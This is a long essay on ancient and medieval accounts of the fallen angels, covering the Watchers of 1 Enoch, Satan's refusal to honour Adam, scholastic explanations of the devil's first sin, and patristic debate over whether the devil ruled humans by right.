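The Book of the Watchers, the first part of 1 Enoch, tells a longer story about the angels whom Enoch sees as fallen stars. According to Fortress Press, it probably took its present form by the middle or late third century BCE. "Watchers" is a name for angels who do not sleep. Unlike the shepherds, these angels have no commission on earth. In the translation Schiffman prints, they see the beautiful daughters of men and decide to take wives. Their leader Semyaz, the Shemhazai of the later midrash, fears that the others will back out and leave him solely responsible for "this great sin". So they all swear an oath to go through with it, knowing that it is wrong.

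Their wives give birth to giants 300 cubits (roughly 135 metres) tall. The giants eat everything people can produce, then the people, then one another, and the earth complains about them. God sends the archangel Raphael to tie up another leader, Azaz'el, and bury him under sharp rocks in the desert until the day of judgment. When giants die, they leave behind evil spirits that attack people and make them ill. The spirits keep doing this until the final judgment, so imprisoning the angels does not end the harm they began.

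God's rebuke in chapter 15 concerns the kind of beings the angels are. God gave men wives because humans die and need children to continue their kind, but he made no women among the angels, who live forever and need no children. The angels have also reversed their role. When Enoch, a human, brings God a petition on their behalf, God replies that they should be petitioning for humans.

The other half of the story concerns teaching. Schiffman (1994), in *Reclaiming the Dead Sea Scrolls*, distinguishes two strands that an editor has woven together, one about the marriages and another in which Asael, the same angel as Azaz'el, leads the revolt and teaches forbidden crafts. The Watchers' lessons cover a wide range:

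- Azaz'el shows people how to make swords, knives, shields and breastplates.
- He also teaches them to make bracelets, dyes and eye make-up, and to use precious stones.
- The Watchers teach their wives spells and the use of roots and plants.
- Other angels explain how to read signs in the sky.

In the text, these lessons do real harm. Adultery spreads after Azaz'el's teaching, and everyone's conduct becomes corrupt (8:2). God tells Raphael to heal the earth so that humanity will not die out because of the secrets the angels taught (10:7). The knowledge could therefore have destroyed the human race even without the giants. In chapter 16, God tells the Watchers that men and women are "multiplying evils on the earth" through the mystery these angels revealed. Humans do the evil here, and the angels are guilty of making it easier.

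The ancient author seems to object both to what the Watchers taught and to their teaching it without permission, and does not separate the two. Fortress Press summarises the secrets as ones that promote violence and promiscuity. That fits swords and, to the author's mind, cosmetics, but it fits root-cutting less well, since people also use roots as medicine. In chapter 16, God complains that the mystery was stolen. Elsewhere in the same collection, angels sent by God teach secrets without doing wrong. One archangel tells Noah how to survive the Flood, and Enoch learns what he knows about the future from angels.

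Genesis 4 gives a different origin for metalworking. There it begins with Tubal-cain, a human descendant of Cain, and no angel is involved. If people could discover it for themselves, the Watchers at most gave it to them sooner. Fortress Press compares Asael with Prometheus, who stole fire for humans in Greek myth. But Greek poets could treat Prometheus as a benefactor, while 1 Enoch presents Asael's gifts only as harmful. Fortress Press also suggests that the giants stand for the Greek kings whose wars were devastating the region when the story took shape. An author who had lived through those wars had good reason to see swords as a curse.

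Jubilees begins the story differently. God himself sends the Watchers to earth to teach people and do justice, and they become corrupt only after living among humans. Like the seventy shepherds with their flock, they are appointed to their role before they go wrong. This version also keeps sin out of heaven, as the later midrash does.

### Satan refuses to honour Adam

The *Life of Adam and Eve* gives an angel a different reason for turning against humans. Adam and Eve have left Eden and are doing penance, hoping that God will take them back. Adam stands up to his neck in the Jordan and Eve in the Tigris. After eighteen days Satan comes to Eve disguised as a shining angel and tells her that God has forgiven them, and she leaves the water. When Adam recognises him, Eve asks Satan what they did to deserve this persecution.

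Satan explains his fall in chapters 12 to 16 of *The Life of Adam and Eve* (Hanover College's English version of the Latin text). After God made Adam in his image, the archangel Michael presented Adam to God and then called on all the angels to worship "the image of the Lord God". Michael worshipped first, but Satan refused, saying, "I will not worship him who is lower and posterior to me." He argued that Adam should worship him because he had existed first. The angels under him also refused. Satan threatened to set his seat above the stars and be like the Most High only after Michael warned that God would be angry. God threw Satan and his angels out of heaven. Satan could not bear to see Adam and Eve happy, so he tricked Eve into losing Eden as he had lost his own place.

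In this story Satan is right that he is older than Adam and greater in nature, and Anderson (2000), in *The Fall of Satan in the Thought of St. Ephrem*, says that his reaction is quite understandable on one level. Anderson compares him with the older brothers in Genesis, such as Esau, whom God passes over in favour of a younger one. John the Baptist is in a similar position in John's Gospel, where Jesus comes after him but ranks ahead of him, yet John accepts this gladly.

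Satan wrongly thinks that age and nature decide who should receive honour. When Michael asks him to honour Adam as God's image, he answers as if Michael had called Adam the greater creature. But his complaint is partly reasonable, because God's image is still a creature and an angel had good reason to be careful about worshipping one. The angel in Revelation stops John from worshipping it because it is a creature too.

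In the Armenian and Georgian versions of the *Life*, Satan uses his own grievance to recruit the serpent. He asks why the serpent, which is older than Adam, should bow to Adam every morning and eat worse food than he does. The Greek and Slavonic versions leave out the story of Satan's fall. Only a few Greek manuscripts include the argument about age, and the scholar Michael Stone has asked whether the Greek version once included the fall as well.

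The date of the *Life of Adam and Eve* is equally uncertain. Posen Library's *Satan's Rebellion and Expulsion from Heaven* traces the book to a Hebrew original from Judaea in the first or second century CE. Anderson and Stone, in *An Electronic Edition of the Life of Adam and Eve*, think most scholars favour a Greek original, and they date its composition only to between the third and seventh centuries. They leave open whether the writer was Jewish or Christian, but Christians copied and expanded the book. de Jonge and Tromp (1997), in *The Life of Adam and Eve and Related Literature*, consider the Greek version the earliest and date the oldest manuscripts used by the first editor of the Latin version to between the ninth and twelfth centuries. The story of the refusal may therefore be older than the book or a later addition to it.

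A rabbinic story in Genesis Rabbah seems to reply to an account in which angels worshipped Adam. In it, the angels mistake Adam for God and are about to call him "Holy". God puts Adam to sleep, and the angels realise that he is only human. Rabbi Hoshaya compares God to a king who pushes his governor out of the chariot when the crowd cannot tell which of them to salute. Anderson cites an earlier scholar, Alexander Altmann, who thought the story made sense only as such a reply.

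The story of the refusal appears seven times in the Qur'an, which dates from the seventh century and which Muslims regard as the word of God. In 7:11-12 and 38:71-76 God himself, rather than an archangel, tells the angels to bow to Adam, and all of them do except Iblis, the Qur'an's name for the devil. God asks what prevented him, and he replies that he is better, because God made him from fire and Adam from clay. He argues from materials rather than age, but he makes the same claim that the superior should not bow to the inferior. He never threatens to take God's place, and in the verses that follow he still addresses God as his Lord and asks for time until the resurrection so that he can lead people astray. Muslim scholars have long argued over whether he was an angel, because 18:50 says that he was one of the jinn, beings whom God made from fire.

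### Isaiah 14, Ezekiel 28 and the wish to be like God

Most Christian theologians came to prefer another motive, pride, which they found in two prophetic poems about foreign kings. Isaiah 14 mocks the king of Babylon as a fallen "Day Star", or "Lucifer" in Latin. He had told himself he would climb above the clouds, set his throne above the stars and make himself like the Most High. He goes down to the world of the dead, where onlookers ask whether this is the man who shook kingdoms. Ezekiel 28 condemns the ruler of the rich trading city of Tyre for claiming to be a god. A lament then describes him as a perfect being in Eden, covered in jewels. His heart grew proud because of his beauty, and God threw him down.

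Isaiah 14 addresses the king of Babylon and Ezekiel 28 the king of Tyre, and neither poem mentions Satan. Ezekiel even tells the ruler of Tyre that he is a man and not a god. Origen, a Greek theologian of the third century, argued that some of the language was too grand for any human king and must describe the devil. The lament over the king of Tyre gives him some support, because the Hebrew text seems to call its subject a cherub. Isaiah 14 gives him less support, and Calvin rejected the idea that it was about Satan. The poems are therefore weak evidence that either prophet meant to describe a fallen angel. They matter because Augustine and later Western theologians read them as accounts of the devil's pride.

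The two motives compete in a Greek collection of questions falsely attributed to the fourth-century bishop Athanasius. Asked whether the devil fell because he would not venerate Adam, its author dismisses the story as nonsense. He says the devil fell before Adam existed, and cites Isaiah 14. Another Christian writer, Bartholomew of Edessa, attributed the story to Muslims and said it was not Christian. Anderson explains this hostility by what Christians believed about Jesus. If every angel had already bowed to Adam, the honour that angels pay to the risen Christ would only repeat what the first man had received. That may well be part of the reason, but a simpler one is that the Bible included Isaiah and not the *Life of Adam and Eve*.

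The two motives give humans different roles in the revolt. An angel who resents serving an inferior might have stayed loyal indefinitely if God had never asked him to honour one, so the creation of humans sets off his revolt, and he becomes their enemy because they displaced him. An angel who wants to be like God can rebel before humans exist. He may attack them later out of spite, but they did not cause his fall. In the *Life* the two motives are connected, because Satan reaches for God's throne only when he faces punishment for refusing to honour Adam.

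John Milton, the English Puritan poet, combined them in *Paradise Lost* (1667). God presents his Son to the angels and commands them to bow, and Satan takes this as an insult to his own rank. He has also heard a rumour that God will create a race less powerful than the angels but more favoured. After his defeat he wants revenge on God, but he decides that heaven is too strong to attack and that harming these new creatures would be "some easier enterprise". It is not clear from any of these accounts why a mind so much greater than a human one would think it could win, or would want what it knew it could not have. Later theologians tried to explain this.

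## How a mind without ignorance or weakness could choose wrongly

Milton's Satan is already proud and resentful when readers first meet him, but theologians had to explain an earlier moment, when nothing was yet wrong with any angel.

We can usually explain why a person did wrong by ignorance, anger, bad habit, or someone else's persuasion. None of these explains the first angel's sin. It had no body and so no bodily passions, it had no past in which to form habits, and no devil yet existed to tempt it. According to Aquinas, its mind grasped the natures of things directly and without mistakes.

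Christian theologians also held four beliefs that are hard to combine:

- God made every angel good and gave it the desires with which it began.
- The angels' minds and wills worked as God intended.
- Some angels sinned.
- Those angels were to blame for it, and God was not.

Giving up any of the four would end the difficulty. The Manichaeans, whose religion Augustine followed as a young man, traced evil to a power that had opposed God from the start. The Greek philosopher Porphyry thought one class of demons was deceitful by nature, a view Aquinas quotes and rejects in the *Summa Theologiae*. Calling the first sin pride, as Augustine and most later theologians did, does not solve the problem. In *Anselm of Canterbury on the fall of the devil*, the Oxford theologian William Wood (2015) points out that a creature with a sound mind would still need some reason to think itself more worthy of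 love than its maker.

### Augustine and the missing cause

Augustine says in *City of God* that good and bad angels have the same nature and differ only in what they love. The good ones hold fast to God, while the bad ones turned from him to themselves, which Augustine calls pride. He argues that nothing could have made their will bad. A good will would not have made another will bad, and a bad will would itself need explaining, and so on back to a first bad will that no other will had made. An object could not have done it either, because everything God made is good, and the wrong lies in how someone wants a thing.

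He supports this with a story about two men, exactly alike in mind and body, who see the same beautiful body. One wants to enjoy it unlawfully and the other stays chaste. Neither the beauty nor their temperament explains the difference, because both are the same for each man. An evil spirit's whispering would not explain it either, if we suppose that the spirit whispered to both. The only remaining difference is that one man was willing to give up his chastity and the other was not.

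Augustine argues that an evil will has no efficient cause, meaning something that produces it as a carpenter produces a table. It has only a "deficient" cause, a falling short of something. Looking for an efficient cause is like trying to "see darkness, or hear silence". Creatures can fall short, Augustine adds, because God made them out of nothing, whereas God's own nature cannot fail in any way. A will fails voluntarily, so God is just in punishing it.

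This explains why an angel could fall, but not why only some did, since God made every angel out of nothing and most theologians thought that the majority stayed loyal. The comparison with darkness also helps Augustine less than it seems to. Darkness is only the absence of light, but it usually has an explanation, such as someone putting out the lamp.

Augustine suggests that the angels who fell may have received less grace than the others. Alternatively, all the angels may have begun as equals, and some fell through their own bad will while God gave the rest more help. If God's help made the difference, though, he seems to share responsibility for the fall. Augustine's defenders answer that nobody forced the fallen angels, who acted on their own desires. Wood thinks this is not enough, and that Augustine makes the devil's sin intelligible only by making God responsible for it.

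Seeman (2025), in *Lucifer's disordered love and the first-person perspective*, tries to repair Augustine's account, which seems to make the fall either arbitrary or the result of a flaw in God's work. Seeman argues that even an all-powerful God cannot give a creature his own first-person awareness of his goods. An angel is aware of its own goods in the first person, but of God's goods only as someone else's. Its own goods could therefore attract it in a way that greater goods did not, without any defect in the angel. This improves on Augustine's account by giving the devil a motive, but it does not explain why only some angels fell, since the good angels had the same limited point of view.

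### Anselm's experiment with one will

Anselm (1033–1109), an Italian monk who became archbishop of Canterbury, wrote the short dialogue *On the Fall of the Devil*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm of Canterbury* dates it to his earlier years at the abbey of Bec in Normandy. A student in the dialogue asks how the devil can be to blame for lacking perseverance, the gift of staying good, if God did not give it to him.

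The teacher answers that a gift must be accepted as well as offered. In Wood's illustration, if John offers Tom a horse and Tom refuses it, John has not given Tom a horse, but this is Tom's doing. God offered perseverance to every angel, and the devil did not take it. The devil wanted perseverance, but he gave it up for something he wanted more, just as a miser gives up coins he still wants in order to buy bread.

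To explain how the devil could want something more than perseverance, Anselm imagines God making an angel in stages. At first it has a mind but no inclinations. It could never start wanting anything, because it would first have to want to start, so its first inclination must come from God.

Suppose that God gives the angel only the will for advantage, an inclination towards its own happiness. The angel would want to be as happy as possible, and the more it understood, the higher it would aim. If it realised that being like God was the greatest happiness, it would want that. If it could have only the pleasures of animals, it would want those. As *Why Can't the Devil Get a Second Chance?* (2017) explains, it would not care whether what it wanted was just. Yet Anselm does not call its will unjust, because the angel wants only what God made it want and could not want anything else.

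Next, suppose God gives the angel only the will for justice, an inclination towards what is right. This angel never goes wrong, but Anselm says it isn't just either, for the same reason, since it wants what is right only because it cannot do otherwise.

Many readers will resist this second verdict, since someone who could not bring herself to torture a child seems better for it. Anselm also believed that God cannot sin and is perfectly just, so he could not have thought that justice always requires being able to do wrong. In his dialogue *On Freedom of Choice* he defines freedom as the power to keep justice for its own sake, and denies that the power to sin is part of it. But God is just of himself, whereas the angel received everything from God, so any praise belongs to God unless the angel can do something with what it received.

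Finally, God gives the angel both inclinations, to be happy and to do right. It can pursue happiness within the limits of justice or beyond them. Either way it acts on an inclination of its own, and God has not settled which it will choose, so only this angel can deserve praise or blame.

The devil, who had both inclinations, wanted some benefit that God had forbidden for the time being. Anselm calls it only "an extra something". It was a real good, and God later gave it to the angels who had waited.

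In Anselm's account, the devil could not have been certain that God would punish disobedience. If he had been, his will for advantage would also have favoured obedience, and he would have had nothing to choose between. The angels knew that disobedience deserved punishment, but not that God would impose it. Michael Barnwell's *The 'harder problem' of the devil's fall is still a problem* (2016) lists the reasons Anselm gives them for doubting that he would. God had never punished anyone, and he seemed unlikely to condemn a creature he had made good. He had also decided how many creatures should be happy with him for ever, and the angels did not know that he could make up the number with humans. The devil was therefore not fully informed, but his ignorance does not excuse him, any more than a thief is innocent because he expects his victim not to call the police.

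When the student in Anselm's dialogue asks why the devil preferred the forbidden benefit, the teacher answers, "Simply because he willed it." Barnwell asks why Anselm bothered to construct two wills if his answer is that the devil sinned because he wanted to. The two wills make the devil's choice easier to understand. In Augustine's account the devil's will simply fails, and it is hard to see what attracted him, whereas Anselm's devil has a good reason to obey and an understandable reason to disobey. Anselm leaves unexplained only why the devil acted on one reason instead of the other, which is equally hard to explain in any free choice between two things a person wants.

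### Aquinas on sinning without a mistake

Accounts of free choice fall into two broad kinds. Intellectualists think that the will follows the mind's judgment about what is best, and voluntarists think that the will can go against it. Kevin Timpe's *The Arbitrariness of Primal Sin* tests both on the devil's sin. A common objection to voluntarism is that it makes free choices incomprehensible, so one might expect intellectualism to explain the first sin better.

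Aquinas is usually classed with the intellectualists. In *On Fallen Angels*, part of his early commentary on the standard medieval theology textbook, he says that a choice can look right when one considers only some of the facts and wrong when one considers them all. An angel could therefore err in a choice without being mistaken about the nature of anything. Church Life Journal's *Surnaturel*, an extract from a book by the French Jesuit Henri de Lubac, follows the argument through Aquinas's later works. By the time of the *Summa Contra Gentiles*, Aquinas had stopped speaking of an error in the angel's mind. The angel judged correctly that its own good was good, but did not direct that good towards God.

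The *Summa Theologiae* distinguishes two ways of sinning. One is to choose something bad, such as adultery, which always involves some ignorance or error, at least at the moment of choosing. The other is to choose something good without following the rule that governs it, as when someone prays but disregards the order of prayer the church has laid down. This person need not be mistaken about anything. In the first article of question 63, Aquinas says this kind of sin requires only an "absence of consideration" of what one ought to consider. The angel sinned in this way, by seeking its own good without regard to God's will.

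Aquinas thinks that only God's will can never depart from the rule of right action, because it is that rule. In his comparison, a craftsman cutting wood could never make a wrong cut if his own hand set the standard for straightness. Every creature, even the best possible one, has to measure its choices by something outside itself, and can fail to. In his early commentary, Aquinas says that a free creature that is by nature unable to sin would be a contradiction.

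Some of Aquinas's followers disagreed. John of St Thomas, a seventeenth-century commentator, held that an angel could not sin if one considers only its natural powers and the goals that suit them. The idea has some support in Aquinas's late work *On Evil*, where he says that the devil's sin could not have concerned anything natural, since angels had all their natural perfections from the start, so it had to concern a happiness beyond their nature that they did not yet have. De Lubac answers that Aquinas repeats the general rule in the same work, without exceptions, and de Lubac seems to be right about the texts.

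In the third article of New Advent's *Question 63. The malice of the angels with regard to sin*, Aquinas argues that the devil could not have wanted to become God's equal. The devil knew this was impossible, and no creature wants to become a higher kind of thing, because it would no longer exist. A donkey, for example, does not want to be a horse. The devil wanted to be like God only in having his final happiness through his own power instead of receiving it as a gift. Aquinas notes that this agrees with Anselm's view that the devil wanted something he would have received if he had stayed loyal.

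The devil's wish to rule came from his wish to be self-sufficient. Aquinas reasons in the same article that whatever exists by its own power is the cause of things that do not, so a creature that wanted to be self-sufficient would also want others under it. In the *Summa Contra Gentiles* he describes the sin as wanting to direct others while refusing direction from anyone higher. Aquinas had argued that higher minds hold their authority only by God's appointment, so the devil wanted the authority without the appointment. For Aquinas, the devil's pride came before his envy of humans, which reverses the order of events in the *Life of Adam and Eve*.

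Like Augustine, Aquinas still has to explain why the angel did not consider what it should have. In *On Evil* he returns to the example of the craftsman. A carpenter who is not looking at his ruler does nothing wrong until he starts to cut, since nobody can look at a ruler all the time. So Aquinas does not need an earlier sin to explain the first one. He adds that the carpenter's failure to use the ruler needs no cause beyond the will's freedom to act or not act. This is Anselm's answer, reached by a different route, and it is no more complete than the voluntarist's explanation.

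The explanation from inattention may also be less plausible. Scott MacDonald, a modern philosopher, gives a similar account. His example is a man who goes for coffee with a colleague because he isn't thinking about his promise to take his children to the park. Wood finds the comparison unconvincing when the stakes are so high, since someone who sees the *Mona Lisa*, wants it and tries to steal it has not merely failed to think about the guards.

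Aquinas has a partial defence. He holds that angels do not think of everything at once, and that at the beginning they did not see God directly. They knew him through what he had made, above all through their own nature, in which they saw his likeness. That likeness was very good, and an angel could have looked no further. This makes the oversight easier to imagine, though it was still an oversight about the most important thing the angel knew.

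### Scotus on wanting happiness too much

In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned a long list of propositions that he thought philosophers were teaching, including the claim that the will cannot act against what a person actually knows at the time. The condemnation gave later theologians more reason to separate wrongdoing from any failure of the mind. John Duns Scotus (about 1266–1308), a Scottish Franciscan, did so most thoroughly, in the sixth distinction of the second book of his *Ordinatio*.

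Scotus adopted Anselm's two inclinations but changed what they do. He agreed that a creature with only the will for advantage would want its own happiness as much as it could, and would not be at fault. For Scotus, the will for justice is the will's own freedom, which lets a creature want happiness less than it otherwise would because something else matters more. An angel that could restrain its desire for happiness and did not was therefore to blame, even if it understood everything relevant to the choice.

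Scotus also worked out the order the devil's acts must have followed. Nobody rejects a thing except out of love for something else, so the first bad act was a kind of love. Love can mean caring about someone or wanting some good for that person, and the caring has to come first. So the devil began by loving himself too much, then wanted happiness for himself too much, and came to hate God because God stood in the way.

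Happiness is a good thing to want, but Scotus lists several ways of wanting it wrongly. The devil may have wanted it more for his own sake than for God's, wanted it at once instead of waiting until he had earned it, or wanted to get it by his own power. Scotus thought the nearest traditional sin was lust, in a broad sense that covers any excessive enjoyment, and that pride was not quite the right name. He remarked that somebody could enjoy geometry in the same immoderate way.

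Scotus, unlike Aquinas, thought an angel could have wanted to be God's equal. People can wish for things they know to be impossible, such as never dying, though they cannot set about getting them. The devil could therefore have wished for equality with God without thinking he could achieve it. This partly explains why he would want something he knew he could not have, but not why he acted as though he could win.

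Scotus gives the devil a more convincing motive than Aquinas does, since loving oneself too much is easy to understand. But he gives up the idea that knowledge protects anyone from sin. If an angel can know exactly how much it should love itself and still love itself more, a better mind would not have kept it from sinning.

### Wood's model of a rational rebellion

Wood thinks these discussions treat two problems as one. The first, which he calls the hard problem, is how the devil's choice could be both free and morally significant. If the devil's desires caused the choice, God was responsible, because God gave him those desires. If nothing caused it, the choice looks like an accident that happened to him. Wood believes Anselm solved this problem with his theory of two wills.

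It is harder to explain how the choice could have made sense to the devil. Suppose someone can either accept a fortune or jump out of a twentieth-floor window. If he jumps, his freedom to jump does not explain much. Even if he gives up the fortune for a very nice piece of cake, people will want to know why. On the traditional view, God is worth incomparably more than any fortune, so the devil's choice is even harder to explain.

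To keep the devil's choice from being absurd, Anselm supposed that the devil was uncertain about punishment. But Anselm did not say how strongly the devil wanted the forbidden good compared with perseverance. If God made him want the forbidden good more, God set him up to fall. If God made him want perseverance more, the devil acted against his own preferences. If he wanted both equally, God had put him where he could easily fall.

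Wood borrows his solution from the economics of shopping. A shopper with $100, choosing between burgers at $10 and hot dogs at $5, can buy ten burgers, twenty hot dogs or a mix of the two. Economists assume that the shopper prefers more to less and usually gets less pleasure from each extra burger than from the one before. A rational shopper buys the combination that gives the most satisfaction for the $100.

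In Wood's model, the angels divide a limited supply of something, such as effort or attention, between perseverance and the forbidden good. He gives no figures for the angels, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the model. Suppose an angel has 200 units of attention, and each unit obtains one unit of either good. If it devotes *P* units to perseverance and *F* to the forbidden good, its happiness is √(3*P*) + √(2*F*). The square roots mean that each extra unit of a good adds less happiness than the one before, and the 3 and the 2 mean that God has made the angel care more about perseverance.

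| How the angel divides its attention | Perseverance | Forbidden good | Happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best it can do for itself | 120 | 80 | 31.6 |
| An even split | 100 | 100 | 31.5 |
| What God asks for | 150 | 25 | 28.3 |
| The forbidden good only | 0 | 200 | 20.0 |

Left alone, the angel settles at 120 and 80 and has no reason to change. God then tells the angels to want less of the forbidden good. Wood represents this as asking them to act as if that good took more attention than it does. If they act as if each unit of it took two units of attention instead of one, the best division is 150 and 25, which leaves 25 units of attention unused. An angel that obeys loses 3.3 points of happiness. The devil keeps the original division and, as long as God does not punish him, is happier than if he had obeyed.

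His choice is free, because both divisions are open to him. It is also rational from his own point of view, and it comes from God-given desires that are good in themselves. Wood adds two further stages to account for how bad the devil became. Delighted that he seems to have got away with it, he wants the forbidden good more and more, until he prefers it to perseverance. His desire then becomes like an addiction, in which each extra unit adds more pleasure than the last, and he spends all 200 units on the forbidden good. That would have been the worst division in the table by his original tastes, which he no longer has.

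Barnwell accepts that Wood has found a real problem but not that he has solved it. One difficulty is that the devil falls while he still cares more about perseverance than about the forbidden good. His offence therefore looks small for an endless punishment, and Wood hoped to avoid that mismatch. The later stages of the fall do not help much. If they were bound to follow, the devil's guilt still depends on the small first step. If they were not, an angel could have stopped after that step, and it is unclear whether it would have counted as fallen.

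Barnwell's most serious objection concerns the good angels. They choose 28.3 when they could have 31.6, which a rational shopper never does, so Wood makes the devil's choice reasonable but obedience puzzling. Wood suggests that the good angels may have expected a punishment for disobeying or a reward for obeying. But if they expected a reward that took them above 31.6, obedience was the better option and they deserve no credit for it. It is also unclear why they expected a reward or punishment and the devil did not, when they all had the same evidence. This brings back the hard problem, because either God gave the good angels better judgment, and so made the difference between them and the bad angels, or the good angels were lucky.

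Barnwell's objection is decisive if being rational only means getting as much happiness as possible. Anselm would have denied that it does. In his account, the will for justice gives an angel a reason to obey that does not depend on what the angel gains, and Wood himself says that the good angels chose justice for its own sake. Obedience can therefore be perfectly rational at 28.3. But the devil had the same reason and set it aside, and the table does not measure it. The model therefore shows that disobedience made sense as a way for the devil to get what he wanted, but not that it made sense given all his reasons.

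Barnwell concludes that three options remain. One can hold God partly responsible, accept that the devil's free choice is a mystery, or deny that the story is true. All the theologians chose the mystery, although Augustine came close to holding God partly responsible.

### Why the angels do not change their minds

Aquinas thought that angels never regret their choices, and he explains why in the question of the *Summa Theologiae* that follows the one on the devil's sin. Humans can go back over their reasoning and change their minds. An angel does not reason in steps, and it holds to its choice as firmly as humans hold to the principle that a whole is greater than its part. It is free to choose either way, but it cannot change its choice afterwards. Aquinas quotes John of Damascus, an eighth-century theologian, who said that the fall is to angels what death is to humans.

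This is awkward for Aquinas's account of the sin. If the devil sinned because he did not consider something, he might consider it later and repent, but if he grasped everything at once, it is hard to see what he failed to consider. Aquinas can say that the devil now sees what he neglected and still does not care, because he has already settled on his own good as his goal. But then it is the devil's will that keeps him from repenting, and the quality of his understanding has little to do with it.

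Anselm's explanation follows from his thought experiment. When the devil abandoned justice, he lost his will for it and kept only the will for advantage. He is now like the imagined angel at the stage when it could want only its own happiness, except that he is there through his own fault. He could want to be just in order to become happy again, but he cannot want justice for its own sake, and that inclination was a gift he cannot give himself. Scotus disagreed with both of them. He thought that nothing in an angel's nature fixes its will after one choice, and that the devil remains bad because God no longer offers him the grace to return. On that view, demons still choose freely, and their condition depends more on God's decision than on their own.

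The loyal angels can no longer fall, which theologians call being confirmed in good. Anselm thought they have now received the benefit that the others tried to take, so there is nothing left for them to want that justice forbids. They have also seen what happened to the devil. According to Aquinas, they cannot turn away because they now see God himself. Just as nobody can want something in which they see no good, nobody who sees goodness itself can prefer anything else to it. On his account, this knowledge guarantees a good will, but no creature has it by nature, however intelligent, and the devil sinned without it.

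Aquinas believed that more angels stayed loyal than fell, because sin goes against a creature's natural inclination and what goes against nature happens less often. All four theologians thought the devil wanted something good, such as his own excellence or happiness, but wanted it in the wrong way or at the wrong time. Augustine, Anselm and Aquinas held that this is true of every bad choice, though Scotus was less certain whether a will could ever want evil as such.

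Higher rank, however, may have made the fall more likely. Aquinas says in the *Summa Contra Gentiles* that the first sinner was probably the highest angel, who would not have rested in his own good "had not his goodness been very perfect" (Rickaby's translation). Some lower angels followed him. Others refused, and Aquinas says they were right to withdraw their obedience, although he was naturally their superior. Aquinas's principle that higher minds direct lower ones therefore did not oblige them to follow one that had turned from God.

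Aquinas also considered which order this angel belonged to. Ezekiel's lament for the king of Tyre, which Christians read as a description of the devil, calls him a cherub, although the seraphim rank higher. Aquinas explains in the same question on the devil's sin (available on New Advent) that "seraph" comes from burning love, which no one can have while committing a grave sin, whereas "cherub" means fullness of knowledge, which is compatible with sin.

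## Whether the devil ruled humans by right

Some of the lower angels refused to follow the devil, the first sinner, but humans followed him. In John's Gospel, Jesus calls him "the ruler of this world" (12:31). In Luke's, the devil says that authority over all the kingdoms of the earth is his to give, and he offers it to Jesus in return for worship. Jesus refuses but does not dispute the claim. The devil's word is poor evidence, since John's Gospel also calls him a liar. Early Christians did not doubt that he had real power over people, but they asked whether he held it lawfully.

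The debate over the devil's right to rule is the tradition's most direct treatment of domination by a superior mind that had rebelled. The angels whom God put in charge of nations and the shepherds in 1 Enoch began with an appointment. The devil had a greater mind than any human and controlled humans, but nobody could point to an office that God had given him. The theologians who defended his claim appealed to human consent and God's justice, not to his greater intelligence or strength.

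### The claim that humans sold themselves

The second-century bishop Irenaeus says in *Against Heresies* that the rebel power ruled people unjustly, because they belonged by nature to God. He says that God still won them back by persuasion, since God does not use violence to get what he wants, and that in this way God kept to justice. His point is about how God behaves, and it does not imply that the devil had a right to rule, since someone may have good reasons for not using force even against a thief.

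Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop in what is now Turkey, gave the devil a much stronger claim to humans in his *Great Catechism* (translated in *Nicene and Post-Nicene Fathers, Ser. II, Vol. V*). He compares humans to free people who have sold themselves into slavery. Nobody may take such people from the buyer by force, even if they were born noble, because the purchase was legal. But anyone may pay to get them back. In Gregory's account, humans had traded their freedom for pleasure, so God could not justly seize them and had to offer the devil whatever ransom he would accept.

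The argument is strongest as a claim about God. A just ruler obeys the law even when he is dealing with criminals and nobody could stop him from breaking it. If God takes human choices seriously, he has to take bad ones seriously too, including humans' free choice of the devil. If God had simply cancelled that choice, the devil would have had grounds for complaint.

Gregory then asks what the devil would have accepted in exchange for his captives. The devil suffered from "the disease of the love of rule", so he would give them up only for something better. He saw Jesus heal the sick with a word, walk on the sea and raise the dead, and decided that this one man was worth more than everyone he held. The devil would have been too frightened to approach God openly, so God hid his divinity in a human body. Gregory compares the devil to a fish that swallows the hook along with the bait.

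Gregory admits that this looks like fraud. He answers that the devil had first deceived humans with the bait of pleasure and was deceived in return. He also appeals to God's purpose, arguing that if two people put the same poison in someone's food, one to kill and the other as an antidote, we blame only the first. He even expects the trick to do the devil good in the end by burning the evil out of him, as fire refines gold. There is a similar puzzle in *On the Lights*, a sermon by his friend Gregory of Nazianzus. Nazianzus thought that deceit was the devil's work, yet, as *Divine deceit or the devil's delusion* points out, he seems to describe the devil as the one deceived.

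Another weakness of Gregory of Nyssa's comparison with slavery is that it conflicts with his own attack on slaveholding. There he asked who could buy or sell a being made in God's image, and suggested that perhaps not even God could. By that standard, humanity's sale to the devil was never valid. Gregory could reply that the sale is only a metaphor for sin, but a metaphor cannot show that God owed the devil a ransom.

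### Augustine on a power that exceeded its limits

Augustine, in *On the Trinity*, explains death as a penalty. Because the human spirit left God willingly, it must leave the body against its will. Devils do not die, so in the passage translated in *Victorious Sacrifice*, the devil concludes that he is greater than humans. He even thinks himself superior to Christ, who gave way to him in suffering and whom, according to the psalmist, God made "a little lower than the angels". The devil mistakes a difference in nature, which is only temporary, for a difference in rank.

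Later in the same work, Augustine explains how the devil lost his captives. When Adam sinned, God's justice let the whole human race fall into the devil's power. God did this by withdrawing from the sinner, not by commanding it, and the devil then entered. People remained under God's government, since the devil himself is still under it. But they owed death as a debt, and the devil held them as debtors until he brought about the death of Christ, who had no sin and owed nothing. Justice then required the devil to release the debtors who believed in Christ.

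One could object that a creditor who seizes the goods of a man who owes him nothing must return them, but that his other debtors still owe him. Augustine answers that Christ paid on their behalf what he himself did not owe, so their release does not depend on the devil's overreach alone. Augustine also says that the payment bound the devil rather than enriching him.

God could have overpowered the devil at any time. Augustine thinks God chose to defeat him by justice because the devil had loved power and abandoned justice, and people copy the devil whenever they do the same. Augustine considers power good but thinks it should come second to justice. Gregory thinks God must be fair to the devil because the devil has a claim, whereas Augustine thinks God is chiefly setting an example for humans.

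### Anselm's two thieves

In *Cur Deus Homo* ("Why God Became Man"), written in the 1090s, Anselm argued that the devil had no right to rule humans. The book is a dialogue, and his pupil Boso makes the argument. Boso grants that God might have had to bargain if the devil or the human race had belonged to someone else, but both belong to God. The devil was a servant who persuaded another servant to desert their master, and "both were thieves", because the human being had stolen himself from God. God therefore did not need to win a case against the devil to take humans back.

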